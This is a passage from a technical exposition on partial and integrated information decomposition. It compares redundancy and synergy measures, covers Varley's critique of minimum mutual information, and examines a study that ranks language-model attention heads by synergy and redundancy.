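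The case against MMI is strong but not conclusive. Liardi and colleagues point out that the target's four values could just as well be labelled A, B, C and D, which shows no division into a first and a second bit. Suppose both coins land 0, which is outcome A. Knowing only the first coin leaves A or B, and knowing only the second leaves A or C. Both rule out D, so the sources have something in common. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues report that a measure based on such shared exclusions gives 0.415 bits of redundancy. They conclude that the identity property suits some notions of redundancy but should not be required of all of them.

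RdnXor (the system with a shared letter and an XOR of digits) has the same three mutual informations as the copy, so MMI must give both systems one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, which is right for RdnXor. Hi-Fi must give both systems zero bits of each, which on the usual reading is right for the copy. No measure that uses only these three numbers can be right about both systems. BROJA and $I_{\text{dep}}$ get both right because they use more of the joint distribution.

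BROJA can also give counterintuitive results. Suppose the target is 1 or 2, and a coin flip decides which source shows it while the other shows 0. Only one source shows the target at a time, so it seems natural to assign each source half a bit of unique information. BROJA instead gives half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy, because each source on its own has the same statistical relationship to the target.

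| System (redundancy / synergy, in bits) | Hi-Fi | $I_{\text{dep}}$ | BROJA | $I_{\min}$ | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| AND | 0 / 0.189 | 0.082 / 0.270 | 0.311 / 0.5 | 0.311 / 0.5 | 0.311 / 0.5 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| RdnXor | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| One source displays the target at a time | 0 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

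The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Under MMI, the two-bit copy has twice as much synergy as the AND gate. Under BROJA, the AND gate has half a bit of synergy and the copy has none.

### Synergistic disclosure

Rosas, Mediano, Rassouli and Barrett proposed a different approach in 2020. Their quantity, synergistic disclosure, answers a question about privacy. Someone who sees both sources wants to send a message that says as much as possible about the target while revealing nothing about either source on its own. The synergy is the information in the best such message $V$:

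$$S_{\text{disc}} = \max_V I(V;Y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(V;X_1) = I(V;X_2) = 0,$$

where the sender computes $V$ from the two sources, with added randomness if that helps.

For the AND gate, the best message says whether the two coins match. It leaves the odds on each coin at 50–50. If the coins differ, which happens half the time, the target must be 0. If they match, the target is as likely to be 1 as 0. The uncertainty about the target falls from 0.811 to 0.5 bits, so the synergy is 0.311 bits, between the values for $I_{\text{dep}}$ and BROJA. (A single coin also carries 0.311 bits, since it too settles the target half the time.)

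This definition measures something concrete, but it does not settle the dispute about the two-bit copy. There too, the target determines whether the coins match, and the sender can reveal this without revealing either coin, so the disclosure is one bit, as under MMI.

Disclosure can also fall outside the segment. An example is XOR with biased coins, each of which is 1 a quarter of the time. Fewer messages leave the odds on each coin unchanged than when the coins are fair, and the best one carries 0.20 bits about the target. The co-information is −0.67 bits, so every nonnegative decomposition must contain at least 0.67 bits of synergy. Disclosure therefore measures a different quantity from the other synergy measures, even when the values are close.

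### Normally distributed variables

Many studies of brain signals assume that the variables have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. Under this assumption, BROJA, $I_{\min}$ and MMI coincide whenever there is only one target variable. Barrett proved in 2015 that they also coincide with every nonnegative measure whose redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target. The proof uses a hypothetical system that keeps both source–target correlations and makes the weaker source a noisy copy of the stronger one. Such a system always exists for normal variables, so BROJA's maximum reaches the upper end of the segment.

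Riedl and Rosas therefore call MMI canonical for Gaussian variables, but this depends on the assumption about source–target relations, which $I_{\text{dep}}$ and Hi-Fi do not satisfy. For example, if two independent sources have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the target, synergy is 0.15 bits under Hi-Fi, 0.22 under $I_{\text{dep}}$ and 0.36 under MMI. MMI also assigns these sources 0.21 bits of redundancy, even though they are independent. The coincidence also requires a single target variable, so it does not cover time-series methods whose target is the joint next state of two components.

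Two Gaussian sources can have net synergy because one helps remove noise from the other. Suppose one microphone records a speaker and traffic noise, while a second records only the traffic. The second recording contains none of the speech, but subtracting it from the first makes the speech clearer. Statisticians call the second variable a suppressor. Suppose the first source has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the second has a correlation of 0 with it, and the two sources have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Adjusting for the second source raises the first source's correlation with the target from 0.5 to 0.625. The information about the target rises from 0.21 to 0.36 bits, and every nonnegative measure counts the extra 0.15 bits as synergy.

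Van Santen and colleagues show that, in general, three Gaussian variables have net synergy exactly when adjusting for one source strengthens the association between the other source and the target. Pairwise correlations fully determine the dependence between Gaussian variables, so there is no separate three-way term that could produce synergy. An estimate based on a Gaussian model therefore cannot detect an XOR rule between fair coins, where all pairwise correlations are zero.

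Synergy without a three-way term also occurs outside the Gaussian case. The AND gate is synergistic, but it has no three-way term because its pairwise distributions determine the full joint distribution. Adding noise can introduce a three-way term, depending on where the noise enters. Randomly flipping the gate's output one time in ten creates 0.08 bits of three-way structure, but a noisy threshold on the sum of the inputs, with additive effects on the log-odds, has none at any noise level.

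### Impossible combinations

Researchers might hope that someone will eventually find a measure with all the desirable properties. Several theorems rule this out.

Matthias and colleagues consider three properties that ordinary mutual information has:

- No part of the decomposition is negative.
- Relabelling the target's values, or listing its components in a different order, changes nothing.
- The chain rule holds, so redundancy about a two-part target is the redundancy about one part plus the redundancy about the other part once the first is known.

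Any two of these are compatible, but all three are not, even with only two sources. The proof uses two independent coins as the sources and a target that consists of the first coin and the XOR of both. If the first coin is considered first, the sources share no information about it, because the second coin is independent of it. Once the first coin is known, the first source adds no information about the XOR, so the total redundancy is zero. If the XOR is considered first, neither source alone gives any information about it. Once the XOR is known, each source determines the first coin, so the total redundancy is one bit. The order of the components should not change the total, but here it does.

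Each measure therefore lacks some desirable property. BROJA and $I_{\min}$ violate the chain rule. The shared-exclusions measure satisfies it but allows negative parts, and in the XOR system it gives −0.585 bits of redundancy. Suppose both coins land 0, so the target is 0. One observer sees the first coin and another sees the second, so both know that at least one coin is 0. Three equally likely outcomes remain, and only one has a target of 0. This shared knowledge lowers the probability of the target's true value from a half to a third, so Matthias and colleagues interpret the negative number as misinformation.

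With three or more sources, a second conflict arises, between nonnegative parts and the identity property. Rauh and colleagues showed in 2014 that the two are incompatible under Williams and Beer's axioms. Matthias and colleagues proved this from weaker assumptions, requiring the identity property only for independent sources. They also pointed out that the original proof had additionally assumed that relabelling changes nothing.

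The example has three sources, two independent coins and their XOR, and a target that consists of all three. Any two sources determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of any pair. The sources in each pair are independent, so by the identity property no pair has any redundancy. But each source carries 1 bit about the target, which contains only 2 bits in total, so if no part of the decomposition is negative, some pair must have redundancy. This conflict does not arise with two sources, where BROJA has all the properties involved.

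In *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) locate the problem deeper, in the redundancy lattice, by comparing this example with a larger system. The larger system has three separate XOR triples. Each source holds one bit from each triple, and the target consists of one bit from each source, each from a different triple. In both systems, every bit of the target is available either from one source or from the other two together. The lattice terms are therefore the same, with one bit each in {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}. But the larger system's target contains 3 bits of information, while the smaller system's target contains only 2 because its third bit follows from the other two, so no fixed rule for adding up the terms can give both totals.

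The 2025 proof assumes the identity property for independent sources. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, drop such axioms and assign each term the value its label suggests. They conclude that no change to the axioms can fix the lattice.

That conclusion is too strong for measures that do not follow the labels in this way. For example, MMI gives different terms for the two systems. In both, it counts 1 bit as common to all three sources and assigns the rest, 1 bit in the small system and 2 bits in the large one, to information available from any two sources. The totals of 2 and 3 bits are correct. The drawback is that MMI counts a bit as common to three sources that are pairwise independent. Lyu and colleagues prefer to change the rule for adding up the terms. Matthias and colleagues object that the result would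 no longer be a decomposition of mutual information, and that the terms could not all have the meanings their names imply.

Hi-Fi has its own problem with more sources, because often no nonnegative decomposition has zero overlap on every pair of source groups it compares. Van Santen and colleagues found that no such decomposition existed for 21 to 79 percent of random three-source systems, depending on how they generated the systems, and for 51 to 100 percent of four-source systems.

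These three-source theorems imply that pairwise scores cannot, in general, be parts of one larger decomposition with all the properties people want. They do not make the pairwise scores themselves contradictory, and the language-model study uses only pairs.

### Choosing a measure and checking it

Riedl and Rosas consider no measure universally preferable, because some of the goals behind the measures are incompatible. They advise choosing one to suit the data and the problem. A study of competing decisions might use BROJA because of its decision-theoretic meaning, and one about hiding data might use disclosure. Outside the Gaussian case, they still accept MMI as an upper bound on redundancy. Matthias and colleagues add that decompositions have proved useful in machine learning. In "infomorphic" networks, for example, each artificial neuron learns by optimising quantities from such a decomposition,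 and the networks learn well even though the interpretation of those quantities is open to dispute.

A second measure can serve as a check. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten language-model agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The groups showed synergy under two redundancy measures.

How informative such a check is depends on the second measure. MMI and BROJA must agree if the data are Gaussian and there is one target variable, so their agreement in that case is not evidence that a result is robust. Whether synergy exceeds redundancy is also the same under every measure, since $R - S$ is always the co-information. The preprint on psychiatric symptoms reported consistent patterns across five measures, but Van Santen and colleagues point out that part of this consistency was guaranteed. Comparing MMI with Hi-Fi is a stricter test, because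 they are at opposite ends of the segment. If the same pairs of components rank highest under both, the ranking probably does not depend on the choice of measure.

### What every nonnegative measure agrees on

Some statements need no choice of measure. For two sources and a target, the following hold in every nonnegative decomposition:

- If the co-information is negative, synergy is at least as large as its absolute value. If it is positive, redundancy is at least that large.
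- Synergy is at most $I_{12} - \max(I_1, I_2)$, which is the value under MMI.
- The stronger source has at least $|I_1 - I_2|$ bits of unique information. Whether the weaker source has any can depend on the measure.
- All measures agree exactly if one source carries no information about the target, or none beyond what the other source carries.

With more than two sources, the bounds on redundancy and synergy also hold for any two separate groups of sources, each treated as a single source. Measures that allow negative parts can violate all of these bounds.

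The AND gate therefore has between 0.19 and 0.50 bits of synergy, whichever measure is used. For the two-bit copy, the range is 0 to 1, so whether there is any synergy depends on the measure. Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the co-information and $\delta_{\max}$ alongside any synergy score, which gives readers the whole range. They also recommend reporting the size of the three-way term, for which a standard statistical test exists. A positive MMI score for two attention heads does not by itself show that they have any synergy under other measures, but a negative co-information does.

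## Synergy that persists over time

The decompositions so far need a target, such as the next token. The synergy study of language models instead takes two components at a time and measures how well their present activity predicts their own activity one step later. It uses integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which splits that prediction into 16 terms. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) give the method's current form in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. Several of them also worked on the language-model study or the brain studies before it.

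### The pair's own future

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the present states of two parts of a system, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ their states at the next step. The quantity that ΦID decomposes is the time-delayed mutual information,

$$I(X_1,X_2;\,Y_1,Y_2),$$

which is how much the present state of the pair reduces uncertainty about its next state.

For a single normally distributed series, this information is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$ bits, where $r$ is the correlation between each value and the next (the lag-one correlation). If $r$ is 0.8, each value carries 0.737 bits about the next one. Two independent series of this kind together carry 1.474 bits about their next values.

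The formula has no term for a task or an answer. Two attention heads with steady activity can have high time-delayed mutual information while the model outputs nonsense, so any link between a pair's persistent synergy and the model's performance needs separate evidence.

The formula also covers only two moments. It captures all the information the past carries about the future if the next state depends only on the present one, but otherwise it can miss information from earlier states. It uses only the joint distribution of present and next states. Mediano and colleagues point out that if this distribution comes from passive observation, the results describe predictive ability. A stronger causal interpretation requires a distribution obtained by intervention and some further assumptions.

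### The sixteen terms

An ordinary partial information decomposition could treat $X_1$ and $X_2$ as sources and the joint next state as the target. It would show whether the information is redundant, unique or synergistic now, but not which of these it will be at the next step. ΦID classifies it at both times, which gives four times four terms. Mediano and colleagues group them into six kinds:

| Now ↓ / next → | Redundant | Unique to part 1 | Unique to part 2 | Synergistic |
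|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Storage (persistent redundancy) | Erasure | Erasure | Upward causation |
| Unique to part 1 | Copying | Storage | Transfer | Upward causation |
| Unique to part 2 | Copying | Transfer | Storage | Upward causation |
| Synergistic | Downward causation | Downward causation | Downward causation | Storage (persistent synergy) |

*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the work, shows how to build a system that has only one of these terms. The construction starts with a hidden fair coin. At each of the two moments, the coin's value can appear in both parts, in one part while the other is random, or only in the parity of the two parts (whether they match). Each system carries one bit from the present to the next step.

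- Persistent redundancy: both parts show the coin now, and both show it at the next step. Either part is enough to read it at either time.
- Persistent synergy: the parts match or differ according to the coin, now and at the next step, and are otherwise random. Neither part predicts anything alone, but the parity carries over.
- Copying: one part shows the coin now, and both show it at the next step.
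- Downward causation: the coin is in the parity now and in an individual part at the next step, so a property of the pair determines the state of a part.

The word "causation" is only a label when the data are observational.

Separating the terms matters because older measures mix them. Whole-minus-sum integrated information, for example, subtracts what each part predicts about its own next state from the time-delayed mutual information. It equals 1 bit for a system that only transfers the result of a coin flip from one part to the other, for one with only downward causation, and for one with only persistent synergy. In a physiological example from Mediano and colleagues, 40 healthy people watched the film *Fantasia*, and their breathing helped predict the next heartbeat interval more than the heart helped predict breathing. In the ΦID analysis, this difference came mainly from downward causation.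 Transfer in the strict sense did not differ significantly between the two directions, and copying was larger from heart to breathing.

### From totals to terms

Mutual information and an ordinary redundancy measure provide 15 of the equations needed to solve for the 16 terms. Nine come from the mutual information between part 1, part 2 or both at one time and part 1, part 2 or both at the next. Six come from redundancies with a single target, three forward in time and three backward. The last equation requires a double-redundancy function, which gives the information that both parts carry now and both will carry next.

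The multi-target version of minimum mutual information (MMI) sets this to the smallest of four quantities:

$$\text{persistent redundancy} = \min_{i,j} I(X_i;Y_j).$$

For persistent redundancy to be high, each part must therefore predict both its own next state and the other's.

The first of the calculation's two stages fills a four-by-four table of totals. The rows stand for what an observer can use now (either part, part 1, part 2, or both together), and the columns for the same choices at the next step. Under MMI, each total is the smallest mutual information among the combinations that its row and column allow.

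The second stage uses Möbius inversion to remove the overlap between the totals. The "either part" entry in each column stays as it is. Each part's unique entry is its total minus the "either part" entry. The synergistic entry is the total for both parts together, minus the totals for part 1 and part 2, plus the "either part" entry. Doing the same across each row of the result gives the 16 terms.

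### Varley's objection

Varley (2024) argues in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information* that the MMI version cannot distinguish an integrated system from independent parts that each predict their own future. He compares two systems, each with two binary parts.

In the first system, each part alternates between 0 and 1 regardless of the other. Each part's state fully predicts its own next state, so the pair's state provides 2 bits of information about its next state, 1 from each part. In the second system, only the parity carries over, and the individual states are random. The pair's state provides 1 bit about its next state, but neither part alone provides any.

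Varley measures synergy as the time-delayed mutual information minus the information that the more informative part provides about the joint next state. Synergy is 1 bit for both systems ($2 - 1$ and $1 - 0$) and persistent redundancy is zero for both, so these two values cannot distinguish an integrated system from two unconnected clocks.

Varley's measure is the sum of the four ΦID terms that are synergistic in the present. The language-model study uses only one of them, persistent synergy. The result is worse for that term, because the unconnected pair scores 2 bits and the parity system scores 1 bit.

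### Two independent series

The same thing happens with normally distributed series, which are closer to the recordings that researchers analyse. Consider two independent series, each with a lag-one correlation of 0.8. Part 1 carries 0.737 bits about its own next value and none about part 2's, and the reverse holds for part 2. The totals under MMI, in bits, are:

| Now ↓ / next → | Either part | Part 1 | Part 2 | Both together |
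|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.737 |
| Part 1 | 0 | 0.737 | 0 | 0.737 |
| Part 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Both together | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 1.474 |

Working down the columns, the synergistic entries in the bottom row become

$$0.737,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad 1.474 - 0.737 - 0.737 + 0.737 = 0.737.$$

Working across that row, persistent synergy is $0.737 - 0 - 0 + 0.737 = 1.474$ bits. The full set of terms is:

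| Now ↓ / next → | Redundant | Unique to part 1 | Unique to part 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.737 |
| Unique to part 1 | 0 | 0.737 | 0 | −0.737 |
| Unique to part 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.737 | −0.737 |
| Synergistic | 0.737 | −0.737 | −0.737 | 1.474 |

The terms add up to 1.474 bits, as they should, but persistent synergy alone equals that total and the other terms sum to zero. Varley's measure is the sum of the bottom row, 0.737 bits. MMI produces four negative terms here, although it never produces any for two sources and one target.

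The cause is the two-bit copy problem. Each series predicts a different part of the joint next state, but MMI counts their 0.737 bits as the same information. This error appears in the top right of the table of totals, and its mirror image appears in the bottom left. If both entries were zero, persistent synergy would be zero and the only nonzero terms would be each series' storage of its own 0.737 bits.

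For any two independent series, the persistent synergy under MMI is twice the self-prediction of the less predictable one. If each series has a lag-one correlation of 0.5, the persistent synergy is 0.415 bits, and if each has a correlation of 0.95, it is 3.36 bits. Slowly changing signals can therefore have high persistent synergy without any connection between them.

Public software uses the same rule. The Python library syntropy takes the smallest mutual information over every allowed combination of present and next states, then applies Möbius inversion. brainets' *hoi.metrics.AtomsPhiID* uses the same minimum for persistent redundancy and returns persistent synergy by default. By default, Imperial Mind Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID* also uses MMI and assumes normally distributed data.

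### Connected and unconnected pairs

Two identical series with a lag-one correlation of 0.8 give the opposite result. Every entry in the table of totals is 0.737 bits, so persistent redundancy is 0.737 bits and all the other terms are zero.

Repeating the calculation for three more pairs of series shows how little the score depends on interaction. In the first pair, each series' next value is 0.8 times the other's present value plus independent noise, so the two continually exchange information. In the second, which Mediano and colleagues use as a test case, each next value is 0.4 times the sum of the two present values, plus noise (taken here as independent). In the third, neither series influences the other, but their noise terms have a correlation of 0.9.

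The table also includes $\Phi_R$, Mediano and colleagues' revised measure of integration. It adds persistent redundancy back to whole-minus-sum integrated information, which subtracts that redundancy one time too many.

| Pair (values in bits) | Does either series influence the other? | Time-delayed mutual information | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy | $\Phi_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
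| Independent | No | 1.474 | 0 | 1.474 | 0 |
| Exchanging values | Yes | 1.474 | 0 | 1.474 | 1.474 |
| Correlated disturbances | No | 1.474 | 0.527 | 0.947 | 0.527 |
| Both follow the sum | Yes | 0.737 | 0.306 | 0.126 | 0.431 |
| Identical | No | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0 | 0 |

The independent and exchanging pairs have the same persistent synergy and the same persistent redundancy, although the units in the independent pair don't interact and the past of each unit in the exchanging pair doesn't predict its own future. The pair that follows the sum has less than a tenth of the independent pair's persistent synergy. $\Phi_R$ distinguishes the first two pairs, but it is also positive for the pair with correlated disturbances, so a shared outside influence can be mistaken for integration.

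Another consequence, Varley notes, is that separating two parts can increase their measured synergy. Shifting one of two identical series far enough in time to make them unrelated raises persistent synergy from 0 to 1.474 bits. In the parity system, the same shift reduces it from 1 bit to 0.

He tested this on brain scans of one person from the Human Connectome Project. For 1,000 pairs of brain regions, he shifted the two time series relative to each other, moving values from the end back to the beginning, and averaged the results over 100 such shifts. This keeps each region's own pattern over time but breaks the relation between the regions. Total time-delayed mutual information rose in about 37.5 percent of the pairs. Pairs with more mutual information before the shift gained more synergy from it (a correlation of 0.97). Whole-minus-sum integrated information almost always fell to zero.

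One person's data cannot show how common this is in brains generally, but the objection is mathematical and needs no data. A formula Varley gives for the change in synergy seems to contain a slip. For two series that are already independent, it gives a decrease equal to one series' self-prediction, when there should be no change. The main argument does not depend on this formula.

### Possible replies

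Varley concludes that the MMI function should probably not stay in use in its current form. His note does not seem to have drawn a direct published reply. Mediano and colleagues' 2025 paper, which came out 14 months later, still uses MMI for its main results. (In the 2021 version, MMI was the check and another function was the main choice.)

One of the two reasons they give for relying on MMI is that many redundancy measures reduce to it for normally distributed variables, but that holds only for a single target variable. The independent series are normally distributed and still produce the two-bit copy problem.

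The other reason is that the results hold under a second function, common change in surprisal (CCS). Surprisal measures how unexpected an event is. For each observation, CCS counts only the changes in surprisal that the sources share. Across 1,053 datasets from biology, physics, social systems and simulations, $\Phi_R$ under MMI had a rank correlation of 0.95 with $\Phi_R$ under CCS. But the two versions of $\Phi_R$ differ only in the persistent redundancy they add back, so some of this agreement follows from how $\Phi_R$ is defined. The correlation is also weak evidence that the two functions agree on persistent synergy itself. For the two independent series, for example, CCS gives zero persistent synergy and MMI gives 1.474 bits.

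Changing the redundancy function therefore fixes this example. Any function works if it gives zero redundancy between the independent series, both forward about their joint next state and backward from it. BROJA and Hi-Fi meet this condition in the single-target case. Varley favours a function based on shared exclusions, which he introduced in *Decomposing past and future* (2023). It separates the alternating pair from the parity system but can produce negative terms that are hard to interpret. The MMI version also produces such terms. Varley also mentions that CCS has critics.

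Varley's other suggestion, synergistic disclosure, would not help with his example. For the alternating pair, one can disclose whether the two parts match now without revealing either part's state, and this determines whether they will match next. The synergistic disclosure is therefore 1 bit, the same as for the parity system.

Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a redundancy function to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, and want researchers to show that their findings hold under a different choice. By that standard, researchers who claim to find persistent synergy would need to test the claim with a second function that treats independent parts differently from minimum mutual information (MMI).

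Defenders could instead keep MMI and subtract a null score, computed from the same two series after shifting them in time relative to each other. This removes the false positive for the independent pair, which then scores zero, and leaves the exchanging pair at 1.474 bits. However, it can also hide a real interaction. The pair that follows the sum falls from 0.126 to −0.487 bits because its parts share so much information that shifting them raises the null score.

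A third option is to use more of the 16 terms. The independent series have large storage terms for each part and no transfer, while the exchanging pair has large transfer terms and no storage, so the full table distinguishes them even under MMI. This does not help a study that ranks components by persistent synergy and persistent redundancy alone, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do for attention heads.

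The last reply is to change what the score means. Varley grants that the independent series have synergy in one sense, since predicting the whole next state requires knowing both of them. Persistent synergy under MMI could then indicate differentiated activity, in which each part carries lasting information that differs from the other's. Independent series should then score highly and identical ones should score zero. A group of heads that carry different information could well be important to a language model, and losing one of them could do more harm than losing one of several copies. But a high score would no longer be evidence that the heads interact, or that the model combines the information they carry.

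## How synergistic attention heads are located in language models

In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) ranked brain regions using a procedure that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues later applied almost step for step to attention heads.

### The original study of the brain

Luppi and colleagues analysed scans of 100 volunteers from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain-imaging data. Each volunteer rested for about 15 minutes in a scanner that measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, every 0.72 seconds. The team divided each brain into 232 regions and calculated persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for each of the 26,796 pairs of regions, using the MMI version of ΦID and assuming normally distributed signals.

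To score individual regions rather than pairs, they added up each region's synergy with all the others and ranked the regions from the lowest total to the highest. They ranked the regions by redundancy in the same way, then subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A high result means that a region ranks higher among the 232 for synergy than for redundancy.

Redundancy ranked relatively high in motor and sensory areas, including most visual areas. Synergy ranked relatively high in association areas, which combine information from many sources. These included the default mode network, active at rest and during memory and social thought, and the fronto-parietal control network, active in demanding tasks. Luppi and colleagues compared this map with NeuroSynth, which pools results from thousands of brain-imaging studies. High-synergy regions matched studies of social cognition, memory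 and cognitive control, while high-redundancy regions matched studies of vision, hearing and motion. Synergy also made up a larger share of total information in humans than in ten macaques, while the share of redundancy was about equal.

The team could not reproduce the map's links with brain organisation from altered data. They shuffled the synergy values among pairs, replaced the synergy ranks with random ones that had the same negative correlation with redundancy, and randomised each series to keep its own rhythm but break its relation to the others. Randomising the series is an important check because slowly changing signals have high persistent synergy under MMI even when they are unrelated. But it also removes the redundancy between regions, so it does not show which of the two rankings produced the map. None of the checks used the redundancy ranking alone.

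Redundancy was relatively strong between brain regions with a direct nerve-fibre connection, and synergy between regions without one. Luppi and colleagues suggest that indirect routes give the brain more opportunity to combine different streams of information. Another possible explanation is that the regions without a direct connection have little to do with each other, which would also produce low redundancy and high persistent synergy under MMI.

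### From brain regions to attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues replaced the brain regions with attention heads and the resting volunteers with models answering prompts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing, and emotional or social situations. The prompts range from "Why do people wear sunglasses?" to a request for rules for a sport on Mars.
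2. Have the model generate 100 tokens for each prompt, and record one number per head per token as the head's activity.
3. Calculate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of heads, averaged over time and prompts.
4. Average each head's values over all the pairs it belongs to.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. The result is the synergy–redundancy rank.

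The activity in step 2 is the length, or L2 norm, of the vector that the head produces. If head $h$ outputs the vector $o_{h,t}$ at token $t$, its activity is

$$a(h,t) = \lVert o_{h,t} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k o_{h,t,k}^2}.$$

The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$ both have length 5, so a head that switched from one to the other would reverse its contribution to the model without changing its recorded activity. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a head encodes and suggest measures that take direction into account.

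The length of a head's output also depends on how widely the head spreads its attention. The output is a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions, and averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a length of 1, but their average has a length of about 0.71. Two heads could therefore have related activity because both narrow their attention at the same points in a text, even if they copy different things. The formula also measures the output before the model multiplies it by the weights that write it into the residual stream, so a long vector may become a small contribution to the stream.

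For the mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an expert's activity is the length of its output vector. The router leaves most experts inactive at each token, and an average routed expert is active for about 9 of the 100 tokens. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not explain how they treat the other 91 tokens. If they count an inactive expert as zero, its series mostly records when the router selected it, and two experts could score as redundant or synergistic because of routing patterns.

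The paper also doesn't make clear which redundancy measure it uses. Its methods section gives the formula for Williams and Beer's $I_{\min}$ when it introduces partial information decomposition, but doesn't name a redundancy function for ΦID. The team used code by Mediano and colleagues and followed the approach of Luppi and colleagues, which both suggest that the measure was MMI.

### A peak in the middle layers

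Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the synergy–redundancy rank of the attention heads in each layer. In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, the average was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and low again in the late layers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed the same pattern when they analyzed experts instead of attention heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

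The team connects the shape to an existing account of what layers do, in which early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases, middle layers do the more abstract work, and late layers prepare the choice of the next token. On this account, heads near the input and output mostly pass on the same information, and heads in the middle combine it.

The pattern appears in both heads and experts, which is some evidence that it does not depend on one kind of component. But the published curves do not show how large the effect is, because they use ranks, which discard how many bits separate one head from the next. The team also rescaled each model's ranks to run from 0 to 1 so that models of different sizes would be comparable. A model whose heads differed greatly could produce the same curve as one whose heads barely differed.

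### Ranking four heads

A made-up example with four heads shows what the subtraction of ranks does. Rank 4 is the highest.

| Head | Average synergy (bits) | Average redundancy (bits) | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Synergy–redundancy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.32 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

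Head B ranks first because its redundancy is the lowest of the four, although head A has almost three times as much synergy. Heads B and D are at opposite ends of the ranking, but they differ by only 0.02 bits in synergy and 0.02 bits in redundancy, so a slightly different set of prompts could swap them.

All four heads also have more redundancy than synergy. In the brain study, Luppi and colleagues warn that a positive score describes a region's balance of synergy and redundancy relative to the rest of the brain, and does not mean that its synergy exceeds its redundancy. The scores in any system add up to zero, so unless the two rankings are identical, some units will have positive scores and others negative ones. Evidence of a core therefore has to come from where the top-scoring heads are and what they do, not from the fact that they exist.

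If all heads had the same synergy, the score would be the redundancy ranking in reverse, and the "synergistic core" would be a list of the least redundant heads. The inverted U could then arise if heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours more than middle-layer heads did. Plotting the synergy and redundancy ranks separately by layer for every model would show which of them produces the peak.

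### Efficiency and modularity

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also built two networks from the heads. In one, the strength of the link between two heads is their synergy, and in the other it is their redundancy. They compared the networks on two standard measures, as Luppi and colleagues had done for the brain.

Global efficiency measures how short the routes through a network are. It is the average of $1/d_{ij}$ over all pairs of units, where $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest route between units $i$ and $j$. The length of a link is usually 1 divided by its weight, so stronger links are shorter.

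Modularity measures how well a network divides into separate groups. For a given grouping, it is

$$Q = \sum_g \left[\frac{W_g}{m} - \left(\frac{K_g}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

where $W_g$ is the total weight of the links inside group $g$, $m$ is the total weight of all links in the network, and $K_g$ is what one gets by totalling the links of each unit in the group and adding up those totals. $Q$ is high if the links inside groups are stronger than one would expect from the units' totals alone. An algorithm looks for the grouping with the highest value.

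In every language model tested, the synergy network had higher global efficiency and the redundancy network had higher modularity. Luppi and colleagues had found the same in the brain. Both teams interpret this as a division of labour in which synergy integrates information across the whole system and redundancy supports specialised groups.

The size of the weights may explain part of the difference in efficiency. Doubling every weight halves the length of every route and doubles global efficiency, without changing the network's shape. Luppi and colleagues attribute the higher efficiency of the brain's synergy network to the strength of its links.

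The MMI formula can also produce both results in a system without any integration. One such system has four series, each with a lag-one correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier examples. Series 1 and 2 are copies of each other, as are series 3 and 4, and the two pairs are unrelated. Each pair of copies has 0.737 bits of persistent redundancy and no persistent synergy, while each pair of unrelated series has 1.474 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy.

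| Network | Global efficiency | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 1.23 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The redundancy network splits into two groups because it links only the copies, while the synergy network links all the other pairs and so has short paths throughout. Real heads are neither perfect copies nor completely unrelated, but a model in which some heads duplicate each other and most do not would tend towards the same result. Luppi and colleagues compared their brain networks with random ones, in which each pair's weight lay between zero and that pair's time-delayed mutual information. This comparison makes arbitrary weights an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out duplicated signals.

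### A second map, from mathematics problems

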